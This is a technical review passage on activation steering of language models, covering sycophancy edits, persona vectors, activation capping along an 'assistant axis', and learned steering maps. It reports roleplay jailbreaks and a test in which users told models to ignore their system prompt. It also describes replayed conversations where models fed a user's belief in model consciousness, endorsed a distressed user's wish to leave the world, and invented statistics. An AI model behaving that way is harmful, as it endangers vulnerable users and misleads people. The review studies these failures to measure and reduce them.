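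At full strength (k = 3), Qwen3.8-27B's average score went from +1.29 to −1.76, so its advice favored the side it had previously rejected. Ministral's advice also reversed, but the third open-weight model, Muse Glimmer 30B, did not reverse its advice. Half strength had an intermediate effect on all three. A push with k = 1 would move each average to the other's position, so the edit needed a larger push than a simple swap would.

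At full strength, steering garbled about half of Ministral's replies. Pradhan and colleagues excluded these, so the full-strength result describes only the replies that remained fluent. At half strength, they kept 96% of the replies and the scores moved in the same direction, so the half-strength result is the better evidence for Ministral.

Two controls support the choice of direction. Pushing equally hard along a random direction had no effect, except for a small shift the opposite way on Qwen. Deleting the component along u also left the replies unchanged. The researchers infer that the model stores its agreement redundantly, so later layers can recover it from elsewhere. A strong push can override those other copies, but its success doesn't show that the model represents its position only along u.

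The same push had little effect when the prompt asked the model to argue a given side. The researchers steered only the requests to argue against the model's own position, and all three models still argued the requested side at nearly full strength. The average trace of the model's own side stayed near zero on Ministral and Muse but rose from 0.03 to 0.50 on Qwen. The models apparently compute their agreement in both settings but use it mainly when giving advice.

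### Steering only when the model disagrees

Someone who wants a model to help users with their own reasoning may want it to stop pulling them toward its side, rather than to switch sides. To do this, Pradhan and colleagues steered the model toward agreement only when it disagreed with the user. On the moral questions, where the models' own positions had the strongest pull, Qwen's and Ministral's replies moved toward the user's side, while Muse's barely changed. This edit makes the model more compliant, so it works against the anti-sycophancy edits above.

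Both versions use a fixed direction u. A full reversal needs the sign of u to depend on whether the model agrees with the user, while the selective version only needs to switch the edit on or off. Both are gated edits that need one yes-or-no decision per conversation, and neither needs a learned map to compute a new direction. However, one direction may not work for every subject, because probes trained on different subjects pointed in different directions, even though each probe also worked on the other subjects' data.

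The selective version may not need its switch. When the model already agrees with the user, a push toward agreement might do little harm, because it only moves the model further in the same direction. The natural comparison is a constant push toward agreement in every conversation, but the published conditions don't include one.

In these experiments the researchers knew y from the forced choices. They also simulated a version in which a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt determines whether steering is applied, and report the same result. The table shows how often the probe would have turned steering on.

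| Model | When the model disagreed | When the model agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 77% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70% | 19% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 51% | 34% |

Each question appeared once with each leaning, so the model disagreed in about half the conversations. The probe therefore made the right decision about three quarters of the time on Ministral and Qwen, and 59% of the time on Muse. Those rates come from the data used to fit the probes and would probably be lower on new questions.

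The probe also did not control a live model. The researchers combined replies from earlier runs, using the steered reply where the probe predicted disagreement and the unsteered one elsewhere. This misrepresents false alarms, where the probe wrongly predicts disagreement. A live system would then push the model toward agreeing with a user it already agreed with, but the substituted reply came from a run that used the true value of y and pushed the other way. A live system might therefore handle false alarms better than the simulation did, but it would still miss at least a quarter of the disagreements.

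Asking the model which side it would choose is a simpler way to get y. This takes one extra request, and the answer can then set the sign of the push. If the aim is only to see the opposing case, a second request for the strongest argument on the other side makes steering unnecessary. Steering is more useful when the reply has to remain advice, because the models' own positions showed in their advice.

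## Changing a persona or keeping it stable

A persona is the character a model presents in its replies. Most chat models present a polite, helpful assistant unless prompted otherwise. An operator may want to add a trait to every reply, replace the assistant with another character, vary the character with the situation, or keep the model in its default persona throughout a long conversation.

Adding humor to every reply is a uniform shift, so adding a constant offset to the model's activations is the obvious first choice. Replacing a character is closer to setting the activations to a fixed level, because the old character has to disappear as the new one appears. Preventing drift requires a limit on how far the activations can move. A persona that depends on the situation needs different changes for different inputs by definition, although later layers might produce some of that variation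 from a constant offset.

### Adding a trait to every reply

Constants look promising for single traits, since the shared component alone kept 88% of a LoRA's effect on the four traits that Gröger and colleagues tested. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which automate the extraction of an offset from a short description of a trait. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used their procedure:

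1. A strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts (one prompt asks for the trait, the other suppresses it), 40 questions that could reveal the trait, and a rubric for scoring it from 0 to 100.
2. The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. The vector is the average hidden state over the replies that show the trait, minus the average over the replies that don't. The remaining questions serve for testing.

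CAA and persona vectors are both differences of mean hidden states, but CAA takes those states from a single answer letter, while persona vectors average over all the tokens of free-form replies.

Feng and colleagues extracted vectors for both ends of each of the Big Five personality traits. The table shows how strongly Qwen2.5-7B expressed some of these traits at different steering strengths.

| Trait | −1 | 0 (no steering) | 1 | 2 |
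|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |

They also tested fixed vectors on PersonalityBench, which has about 90 questions per Big Five dimension and a maximum score of 10. On Llama-3-8B, the vectors averaged 9.60, a LoRA 9.61 and detailed personality prompts 9.43. Activation Addition, which also adds a fixed vector, averaged 8.20, so the quality of the vector again mattered a lot.

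Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested persona vectors on a much wider range of 53 traits, covering therapists' manners, general personality and style, teaching, and work as an autonomous agent. They steered Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b at five layers and at strengths up to 2.5, and had gpt-oss-20b score the replies from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained at most 10 points at full strength. Traits that started below 70 were steerable if they gained at least 10 points and intractable if they gained less. They also called a trait intractable if vector extraction failed.

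| Label | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Steerable | 28 | 18 |
| Natural | 24 | 29 |
| Intractable | 1 | 6 |

Exaggerated or undesirable styles gained the most. Hyperbole ranked first on both models, and the top five also included impoliteness and hallucination on Qwen and sycophancy on gpt-oss. All nine agent traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were already natural on both models.

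A first step that takes little compute is to score the unsteered model on 20 to 40 questions. Zeng and colleagues found that this score predicted the label for 92.5% of traits on Qwen and 88.5% on gpt-oss. The agreement is partly built in because the label's definition includes the unsteered score, but the score does show which traits have little room to increase.

### Why some traits resist

A trait can resist being strengthened because the model already shows it. Adding Feng and colleagues' vectors for dependability and calmness barely raises the model's scores, which start at 93.5 and 96.1, but subtracting them lowers dependability to 68.9 and calmness to 54.8. A trait the model already shows can still be steerable downward, which Zeng and colleagues did not test systematically.

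Safety training can also prevent extraction. When Zeng and colleagues tried to extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b, the model refused to write the examples, so there was nothing to average. They then extracted a vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be less restrained, and added it to the original model. The average evil score reached 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44, so most replies were either very evil or hardly evil. In some replies, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading toward harmful content, and then avoided it. A constant offset could produce the behavior once there was a usable vector, so the original failure was in the extraction.

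The cause is less clear for self-interest, which rose only from 7.7 to 20.8 at double strength. Feng and colleagues attribute this to safety training, but they didn't compare models with and without it. They tried five layers at strength 1, and none raised the score above 10.7. On Llama-3-8B, however, their vector for the same end of the dimension, called "antagonistic" there, scored 4.75 out of 5 on PersonalityBench. The small increase may therefore be specific to one model, one vector or one set of questions.

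Some of the traits that Zeng and colleagues labeled intractable may be steerable at only one layer, because the label depends on the average gain over all the layers tested. For example, Feng and colleagues' vector for solitariness, at strength 1, added 15 points at layer 20 but averaged only 6 over five layers, which would miss the 10-point cutoff, although Zeng and colleagues used a higher strength. Neither group trained an offset for the traits it failed to steer, so neither shows that those traits need an edit that depends on the hidden state.

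### Replacing the default persona

Extracted vectors are less successful at producing whole characters. Bas and Novak's vectors for personas such as pirates and vegans did much worse than prompts. But Gröger and colleagues did produce a pirate and a grumpy critic with trained offsets.

*The Assistant Axis* helps explain why a character is harder to steer than a trait. The researchers asked three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the hidden states over the replies for each role. It took 4 to 19 directions to describe 70% of the variation between roles, depending on the model. The direction with the most variation ran from fantastical characters to ones like the default assistant. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as the average hidden state in default replies minus the average over the roles that the models fully played.

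Adding a constant vector that points away from the default assistant persona weakens it but doesn't determine what replaces it. In tests with prompts for jobs such as debugger and economist, the unsteered models usually kept describing themselves as AI. After steering, Qwen 3 32B often invented a human life, with a birthplace and years of experience, while Gemma 2 27B tended to adopt nonhuman identities. At high steering strengths, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose.

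An operator who wants a particular character therefore also needs a prompt or a vector for that character. If traces of the assistant remain in only some replies, an affine edit that sets the level along the axis could remove the difference between replies, but it wouldn't supply the rest of the character.

### Adding several traits at once

Operators often want more than one trait, and the simplest method is to add several vectors. This works well if the vectors are nearly perpendicular and not too strong. When Feng and colleagues added their inventive and nervous vectors at strength 1, the two traits scored 87.9 and 44.8, almost the same as with each vector alone (88.4 and 45.6). The vectors' side effects on carelessness also added up. From a baseline of 2.8, carelessness rose by 0.7 and 7.7 with the vectors applied separately, and by 8.4 with both.

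Steering vectors that overlap can interfere. Suppose the directions for two traits are u = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), and an operator wants to raise the activation's projection onto each by 5. Adding 5u + 5w = (8, 4) raises both projections by 8, because each vector also pushes along the other direction. If the operator instead wants to raise the first projection by 5 and lower the second by 5, adding 5u − 5w = (2, −4) changes them by only 2 and −2. Adding (5, −10) gives the right result, but this vector is 2.5 times as long as (2, −4) and so more likely to damage the text. In both cases, a constant offset can correct for the overlap.

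Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of their 19 general traits on Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at layer 20 and strength 2.5. In 64 pairs both traits remained strong, in 67 one trait dominated, and in 40 both scored more than 20 points lower than they had alone. All 40 failures came from the 120 pairs in which both traits were steerable. A natural trait probably survives better because the model shows it even without the vector. Two vectors at full strength also push the hidden state much further than one does, so some failures may come from too much total steering. Zeng and colleagues did not repeat the test at lower strengths.

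Vectors at different layers can interfere even without overlapping. The first vector changes the hidden states that reach later layers, so a second vector extracted from an unsteered model may no longer point the right way. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, address this by fitting the vectors in sequence. For each trait, they train a linear classifier to separate hidden states for high and low levels of the trait and use its weights as the steering vector. They train the first classifier only on unsteered hidden states, and each later one on a mixture of unsteered states and states steered with the earlier vectors at random strengths.

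The random strengths make the hidden states vary along the earlier directions independently of the new trait, so the classifier learns to ignore those directions and the resulting vectors overlap less. Hoppe and colleagues call the method Sequential Adaptive Steering, but "adaptive" refers only to the training. During generation, each trait has one fixed vector and one fixed strength.

The method was tested on Llama-3-8B with a profile of high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. GPT-4 scored the model's answers to a personality questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5.

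| Edit | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 10.0 |
| Vectors fitted separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.2 |
| Vectors fitted in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.5 |
| Sequential method, random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.8 |

Fitting in sequence produced much larger changes with less damage to the text, and scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same. The choice of layer mattered just as much, since the method hardly worked at random layers. (Normally, it uses the layer where the two classes are furthest apart relative to their spread.)

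The comparison may have been unfair to the separately fitted vectors. Hoppe and colleagues normally allow perplexity to rise by at most 50%, but here those vectors nearly tripled it, so testing them at a lower strength would have been better. They report that sequential fitting gave higher personality scores at any given perplexity, which makes a real advantage more likely, but they did not compare sequential fitting with the simpler correction for overlap in the example above. The questionnaire also collects short self-descriptions, so it doesn't show whether the profile lasts through a conversation.

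### Fitting the persona to the situation

A character who is cheerful at a party and anxious before an exam seems to need different edits in the two situations. Feng and colleagues' method for this, PERSONA-Flow, predicts new strengths before every reply. The model reads a description of the character and the current situation, and gives each Big Five dimension a number from −2 to 2. The edit is then

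h' = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃ + α₄v₄ + α₅v₅

where each αᵢ is the size of the predicted number and vᵢ is the vector for the high or low end of the dimension, depending on its sign. The method ignores numbers smaller than 0.5. This is a gated edit with five gates, whose settings stay the same throughout a reply.

In one example, a food truck owner receives an invitation to a business association while the line of customers keeps growing. The unsteered model wrote a composed reply, and the steered one sounded frazzled. Over 800 such scenarios, a judge preferred the steered reply 73% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, but judges found it more informative only 48% to 61% of the time. Predicting the steering strengths added about 5% to the response time.

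These win rates are all against the unsteered model, so they don't show that the strengths have to change from turn to turn. A fairer baseline would give each character one fixed set of strengths, such as its average over the conversation. Another would put the predicted adjustment into the prompt, for example by telling the model to sound more anxious.

The closest published evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who rounded the predictions to −1, 0 or 1. This lowered the win rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 83% to 75%. Finer control may therefore help, but rounding also halved the maximum strength. Predicting from the whole conversation instead of the current turn lowered the win rate slightly, to 81%.

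Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, instead steer individual MLP neurons. Their method, IRIS, starts with questions on 30 topics, such as work, dating and politics. The model answers each topic's questions once with a prompt for the trait and once with a prompt for its opposite. Neurons that are active at least 10 percentage points more often under one prompt than the other count as persona neurons for that topic.

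For a new question, IRIS measures the same difference in activity and computes its cosine similarity sₜ with the stored pattern for each topic t. It turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1:

eₜ = exp(sₜ) / (sum of exp(s) over all 30 topics)

It then raises the activity of the neurons that support the trait, giving more weight to those from similar topics. It also switches off neurons for the opposite trait if their topic's weight exceeds a threshold.

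The natural comparison for IRIS is NPTI, which steers neurons regardless of topic. On PersonalityBench, IRIS scored 9.59 on Llama-3-8B and NPTI scored 9.43. On a new benchmark that covers all 30 topics equally, the scores were 9.26 and 9.09. IRIS's average score was also higher on four other models, by 0.06 to 0.32 points. Five psychology students ranked replies from four methods, with 1 as the best rank. IRIS's average rank was 2.18 and NPTI's was 2.62.

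The small gains over NPTI look real, but there are several reasons to doubt that they come from adapting to the situation:

- Feng and colleagues' fixed vectors scored 9.60 on the same benchmark and model, so IRIS did no better than the best constant offset.
- The two papers report identical averages for NPTI, Activation Addition, both kinds of prompting and the LoRA. An AI judge would be unlikely to reproduce all these figures in separate runs, so at least one group probably reused earlier results instead of rerunning the methods under its own conditions.
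- The weights may hardly depend on the topic. With the formula above, a topic with a similarity of 0.6 gets only 1.35 times the weight of one with 0.3. If the similarities are all close, the edit is nearly an average over the topics.
- The topic that a separate classifier assigned to a question was among the two with the highest weights only 6% to 27% of the time, depending on the trait and benchmark. Random choice would give 7%.

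Running IRIS with equal weights for all topics would show how much the weighting contributes. A more basic problem is that the benchmarks reward showing a trait as strongly as possible in every situation. A model that was anxious at both the party and the exam could get a perfect score for neuroticism.

### Keeping the default persona from drifting

In the drift experiments in *The Assistant Axis*, three frontier models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their default position on the axis when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their consciousness.

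The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position moved from the previous reply. Practical questions could bring a drifting model back to its normal range. An edit that checks the current hidden state suits this pattern because it can act when the model leaves that range and stop when the model returns.

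Position on the axis is only a rough indicator of risk. In one test, each conversation began with a request to play a character and continued with a harmful question. The further a model's first reply was from the assistant, the more often the model answered the harmful question, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the demon character gave more harmful answers than the angel, even though the two were about equally far from the assistant.

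The activation capping formula from earlier keeps the position from falling below a limit t:

h' = h − u · min(u·h − t, 0)

Suppose the assistant direction is u = (0.6, 0.8) and the limit is 4.

- For h = (5, 5), the position is 7. The minimum of 7 − 4 = 3 and 0 is 0, so the hidden state doesn't change.
- For h = (2, 1), the position is 2. The minimum of 2 − 4 = −2 and 0 is −2, so the edit adds 2u = (1.2, 1.6). The result is (3.2, 2.6), with a position of exactly 4.

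To choose the limit, the researchers collected 912,000 replies from models acting as themselves or playing roles, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the replies' positions. The 25th gave the best balance between preventing harm and preserving abilities, and was close to the average position of default assistant replies. A limit there must therefore give a small push to many ordinary replies as well as correcting extreme ones, since many ordinary replies fall somewhat below their own average.

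Capping had to act at several layers at once to be useful. After trying ranges of different widths and depths, the researchers settled on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. These settings produced the nearly 60% drop in harmful replies mentioned earlier. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence stayed about the same or rose slightly.

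The researchers chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and ability tests that they report, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic. Much of the risk also remains, because the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on the unsteered models, and a 60% reduction would leave 26% to 35%. None of the four ability tests measures harmless role-play or fiction, where the model is supposed to leave the assistant persona.

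The researchers also replayed a few conversations that had gone wrong, using the same user messages but applying capping. In one, Qwen had originally encouraged a user's growing belief that the model was becoming conscious, even after the user mentioned worried relatives. With capping, Qwen expressed uncertainty and gave healthier advice. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognized the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. These cases show that capping can work outside deliberate jailbreaks, but they don't establish how often it does.

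Constant steering toward the assistant also reduced harmful replies to the same kind of jailbreak, with slightly more refusals on some models. The researchers added that vector at one middle layer but applied capping at 8 or 16 later ones, and they didn't compare the two methods' effects on general abilities in their main experiments. The best indirect evidence for capping is Herbster and colleagues' honesty experiment, where edits with a threshold worked as well as a constant vector and did less damage. To test this for personas, one could add a constant vector at the same layers as the cap, adjust its strength until it prevents as many harmful replies, and compare the two on ordinary tasks and harmless role-play.

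## Learned maps and whether their extra capacity helps

Gates and caps change how far an edit moves a hidden state, but not the direction. An edit can also compute the direction from the hidden state, which would suit behaviors that need different directions for different inputs. Published results often favor such edits, but many compare them with extracted vectors, which trained offsets can also beat.

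### How the direction comes to depend on the input

LoReFT, the low-rank edit from the introduction, is the simplest of these. At rank 4 it can move the hidden state h along any combination of four directions, whereas AlphaSteer's matrix can only vary the strength along one. LoReFT's formula is affine in h, although Wu and colleagues describe it as nonlinear. It acts only on prompt tokens.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, choose between several stored directions instead. To make a model more truthful, they record an attention head's outputs on truthful and untruthful answers and sort each set into the same number of clusters, from two to six. They then pair each untruthful cluster with a truthful one, and the difference between the two centers gives a direction. For a new head output a, the edit is

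a' = a + ασ·v(a)

where α is the strength, σ is the head's typical spread and v(a) is the direction chosen for a. One version takes the direction belonging to the nearest cluster. The other, called min-perp, takes the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to a, so as to keep more of the original meaning.

IDEEA pairs untruthful centers with truthful ones so that the directions between them have the highest average cosine similarity. Suppose the untruthful centers are (0, 0) and (0, 4), and the truthful ones are (3, 0) and (3, 4). Pairing them straight across gives the direction (3, 0) twice, while crossing them gives (3, 4) and (3, −4). IDEEA picks the first pairing, so here the edit is the same for every input.

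A third approach gives every hidden state a score s(h) for how strongly it shows the behavior, and moves it in the direction that raises the score fastest:

h' = h + α∇s(h)

K-Steering, the classifier method from the introduction, does this for several behaviors at once. In *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, Li, Li and Huang (2026) train a score for a concept and report stronger and more reliable control than with fixed vectors. Their method also coordinates edits at several layers, so a vector at one layer would be a weak baseline.

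An edit along the gradient of a score s(h) changes direction with the input only if the score is nonlinear. For s(h) = w·h, the gradient is w everywhere, so every input gets the same offset. If h has two numbers and s(h) = h₁h₂, the gradient is (h₂, h₁), so the edit pushes (1, 2) along (2, 1) and (1, −2) along (−2, 1). Raising the score doesn't guarantee the behavior, because a direction can be useful for detecting a concept without controlling it.

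Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, move hidden states along curves. They map h to new coordinates φ(h), built from products and powers of the original numbers, take a straight step there and map the result back:

h' = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αz) + r

Here z is the direction between the two class means in the new coordinates, and r is the part of h that those coordinates can't reproduce. For example, if h is a single nonnegative number and φ(h) = h², adding 9 in the new coordinate moves h from 0 to 3, but from 4 only to 5. The real method finds its coordinates with kernel PCA, which compares h with stored training examples.

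The most flexible of these edits is FLAS, from Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*. It trains a small network v, called a velocity field, and applies it several times:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N)·v(hₖ, tₖ, c)

N is the number of steps, usually three. T sets the total strength, tₖ is the time elapsed by step k, and c is a description of the concept in words. If the velocity were 4 − h, two steps with T = 1 would move h from 0 to 2 to 3, and from 6 to 5 to 4.5. The actual network also uses attention, so the change at one token can depend on earlier tokens.

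| Edit | What can vary | Fitted by | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoReFT, rank 4 | Movement along four directions | Gradient descent on wanted answers | 18,000 per layer of Gemma 2 2B |
| IDEEA, five clusters | Choice of direction in each attention head | Clustering labeled examples | 20,000 to 61,000 directions' entries for Llama 2 7B |
| K-Steering, Steering Vector Fields | Any direction the score's gradient takes | Training a classifier or score | Over a million for a classifier with 256 hidden units and 4,096 inputs |
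| Curveball Steering | Direction and distance along a curve | Kernel PCA on labeled examples | 16 million for 8,000 stored examples from Llama 3.2 1B |
| FLAS | Direction at every step and token | Gradient descent on answers for thousands of concepts | 98 million for Gemma 2 2B |

A constant offset at one layer of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers. FLAS has far more parameters in total, but only about 6,100 for each of the 16,000 concepts in its training collection. An operator who wants only one persona or refusal edit would still need the full set of parameters for that edit.

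### What AxBench measures

AxBench tests whether a model can follow an ordinary instruction while bringing a given concept into its reply. Its main sets contain 500 concepts each, such as "terms related to apple trees". The concepts are automatically written labels for features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split hidden states into many separate features.

A language model judges each reply from 0 to 2 on three points: how well it includes the concept (C), how well it follows the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

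3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a perfect ordinary reply that ignores the concept gets 0. In the standard procedure, each concept has ten test instructions. Five of them serve to choose the steering strength and the other five to measure the result.

AxBench mostly tests a uniform shift, because every reply should include the concept. An edit can score higher by fitting the concept neatly into different replies, but not by leaving the model's behavior unchanged on some inputs, as conditional refusal requires.

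The judge also doesn't check facts. When Jin and colleagues steered a model toward "numerical references" and asked why stars are hard to see in cities, the reply attributed a count of 181,000 artificial lights to a government agency and mentioned $1,200 in environmental damage. The judge gave the reply full marks for following the instruction.

### Vectors, LoRA and LoReFT under one protocol

Wu and colleagues compared trained vectors, LoRA and LoReFT on AxBench, using 72 pairs of answers per concept. They trained all three with their own objective, RePS (Reference-free Preference Steering), which raises

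Δ = (β/|y⁺|)·log p(y⁺) − (1/|y⁻|)·log p(y⁻)

Here y⁺ is an answer with the concept, y⁻ is an ordinary answer, and |y| is an answer's length in tokens. The edited model gives the probabilities. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unedited model assigns y⁺ a much lower probability than y⁻. A second term trains the edit, when applied in reverse, to suppress the concept.

The table gives the overall scores. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a system prompt for each concept.

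| Model and vector's layer | Prompt | Vector | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.08 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.07 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.49 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.55 | 1.27 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

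Greater capacity brings no consistent advantage here. The vector matches or beats LoReFT in the four tests where it acts in the first half of the network. It does worse in the other two, where it acts about three quarters of the way through, which fits Cai and colleagues' finding that fixed vectors get worse near the output. LoRA and LoReFT had the advantage of acting at four layers rather than one, but they still did much worse than the vector on the largest models. Wu and colleagues gave every method the same search budget, but they suspect that a longer search would help LoRA and LoReFT.

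The training objective mattered at least as much as the form of the edit. At layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, a vector scored 0.66 with ordinary training on the wanted answers, 0.76 with RePS and only 0.20 with BiPO, an older preference objective. A difference of means, which needs no training, scored 0.30. A learned map can therefore beat a trained vector just because the vector was trained with a poor objective.

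Prompting clearly leads on the four larger-model tests, but users can undermine a prompt with their own instructions. Wu and colleagues suppressed 20 behaviors with either system prompts or negatively applied vectors, then had users tell the model to ignore its system prompt. On Gemma 3 27B, the better of the two prompt placements scored 0.28 and the vector scored 0.73.

### How much FLAS gains

Jin and colleagues report that FLAS is the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. For concepts absent from training, they list scores of 1.015 for FLAS and 0.762 for prompting on Gemma 2 2B, and 1.113 for FLAS and 1.091 for prompting on Gemma 2 9B.

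Jin and colleagues took the prompting scores, and most of the others, from earlier papers that used different procedures. FLAS replies could run to 256 tokens, whereas Wu and colleagues allowed 128 on the same models. Jin and colleagues also chose a new set of 100 unfamiliar concepts, because the AxBench team hasn't published its own. FLAS was at a disadvantage in using one strength for all concepts rather than tuning it for each. Jin and colleagues estimate that a different draw of 100 concepts could move the 2B model's score by up to 0.038, so FLAS's lead of 0.022 on the 9B model is weak evidence. Its lead on the 2B model is much larger, but measuring its true size would require rerunning the prompts under the same procedure.

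For RePS, their table of competitors lists only the vector version, which scored 0.606 on Gemma 2 2B. The LoReFT version had scored 0.805 on the same concepts. Gröger and colleagues' trained offset can't be added to the ranking either, because its 0.87 came from yet another procedure.

The ablations are more informative, because they use the same concepts and judge throughout:

- With one step instead of three, the score fell from 1.015 to 0.837. Ten steps gave 1.020.
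- Without attention to earlier tokens, it fell to 0.969.
- A network two or three times as deep did no better.

Even a single step of FLAS depends on the hidden state h, so the gain from more steps shows that iterating helps, but not that the edit must depend on the input. A test of that is missing. It would need a version of FLAS whose velocity depends on the concept but not on h, so that each concept has one constant vector for every input.

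Jin and colleagues also found that the edit varies. The changes at different tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, and early steps pointed in quite different directions from later ones. They conclude that effective steering requires curved changes that vary by token. This goes further than the evidence, because a network that can vary its output may do so even where a constant would work. LoRAs also vary their output, yet their shared component alone produced most of the improvement in Gröger and colleagues' tests.

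The gain may also come from the amount of training data. FLAS overtook the listed prompting score on the 2B model somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts, and kept improving up to 16,000. A vector for one concept is trained without data from the other 15,999. Some of FLAS's advantage may therefore come from learning, across many concepts, how to work any concept into a reply.

### Gains over extracted vectors

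The fairest test of IDEEA is against Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which adds one extracted vector to each chosen attention head. Both methods used the same examples, the same way of choosing heads and the same range of steering strengths. Wang, Li and colleagues tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored each method by multiplying its share of truthful answers by its share of informative ones. The second factor matters because "I have no comment" counts as truthful.

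Across six models, this score rose by an average of 34% with min-perp and 16% with ITI. On Llama 2 7B, ITI increased the share of uninformative answers from 37% to 45%, while min-perp cut it to 15%. Choosing a direction by cluster therefore seems to work better than using a single extracted direction, although IDEEA was also tuned over five cluster counts for each combination of its other settings.

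Min-perp's advantage over a fixed matrix is less certain. SEA, an older method, applies the same projections to every input, keeping directions associated with truthful examples and removing those associated with untruthful ones. Its average gain was smaller than min-perp's, at 17%, but the difference depends on Gemma 2 2B, which scored only 0.28 without steering. Min-perp doubled that score, while SEA slightly lowered it. Over the other five models, the published scores give average gains of 20% for min-perp and 21% for SEA.

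Results on other behaviors were also mixed. In a game about dividing money, researchers tried to instill four social traits in Llama 3 8B. The nearest-cluster version raised the measured traits by 292% on average, and ITI raised them by 269%. A system prompt describing how someone with the trait decides raised them by 460%. None of these comparisons includes a trained constant.

The evidence for Curveball Steering has the same gap, because Raval and colleagues compared it only with a difference of means. On multiple-choice questions about traits such as power-seeking, Curveball had the larger effect in seven of eight comparisons on two small models. In open-ended replies, it had the larger effect in three comparisons, the smaller in four, and an equal effect in one. For example, on Llama 3.2 1B, the difference-of-means vector raised rudeness by 86 points out of 100 and Curveball raised it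 by 26.

Curveball's largest win was on corrigibility in Phi 3.5 mini, where it raised the probability of the matching answer by 93 points, compared with 2 for the straight vector. The straight vector moved none of the four multiple-choice behaviors on that model by more than 3 points, which suggests that its layer or strength was poorly chosen. Equal values of α don't mean equal strength, because α is a distance in the original space for one method and in the new coordinates for the other. The main results don't include the fluency scores needed to compare the methods at equal damage to fluency instead.

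Raval and colleagues argue for curved edits on geometric grounds. They estimated the shortest path between pairs of activations through regions with data, and found that it was often much longer than the straight line. On artificial data with adjustable curvature, straight steps left the data region more as curvature increased. These results are a good reason to expect problems from strong straight pushes, but they don't establish that a behavior needs a different push for each input. A moderate push may stay close enough to the data, and later layers can still make its effect vary with the input.

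### What an edit can copy from a weight update

The relation between activation edits and fine-tuning gives a more exact account of what a constant lacks. Suppose a layer multiplies h by a matrix M. Changing the hidden state by Δh changes the result by MΔh, while changing the weights by ΔM changes it by ΔM·h. The two match if

MΔh = ΔM·h

The right side contains h, so the matching Δh generally must also depend on h. A constant Δh can match the update exactly only when ΔM·h is the same for every input.

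Adila and colleagues extend this comparison to the gated MLPs in current models, ignoring terms that are negligible for small changes. An edit before the MLP can imitate changes to its two input matrices but not to its output matrix, whose changes can be imitated by an edit after the MLP. The team applies its own edits after the MLP, at the end of the layer.

The match doesn't make the two kinds of adaptation equivalent. Suppose a layer computes x + F(x), where F is the MLP, and the goal is 2x + F(x). Tuning the MLP's output weights can change only F(x), while a linear edit after the layer multiplies the whole sum. Using both can reach the goal by halving F(x) and then doubling the sum. The approximation may also fail when the changes are large.

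More expressive methods still degrade text when they steer strongly. Xu and colleagues found much the same trade-off between steering effect and text quality for LoRAs and direct weight updates as for vectors.

Expressive power also describes what an edit could do with perfect training. Adila and colleagues tested what edits achieve with actual training, in one of the few comparisons with a trained constant at the same layers. They applied each edit at every layer, searched five learning rates and averaged five runs on six tasks in commonsense reasoning, math and nested list operations. The table shows the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

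| Model | One vector per layer | Rank-1 edit | Rank-8 edit | ReFT, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.6 | −2.8 | −0.2 | −6.5 |
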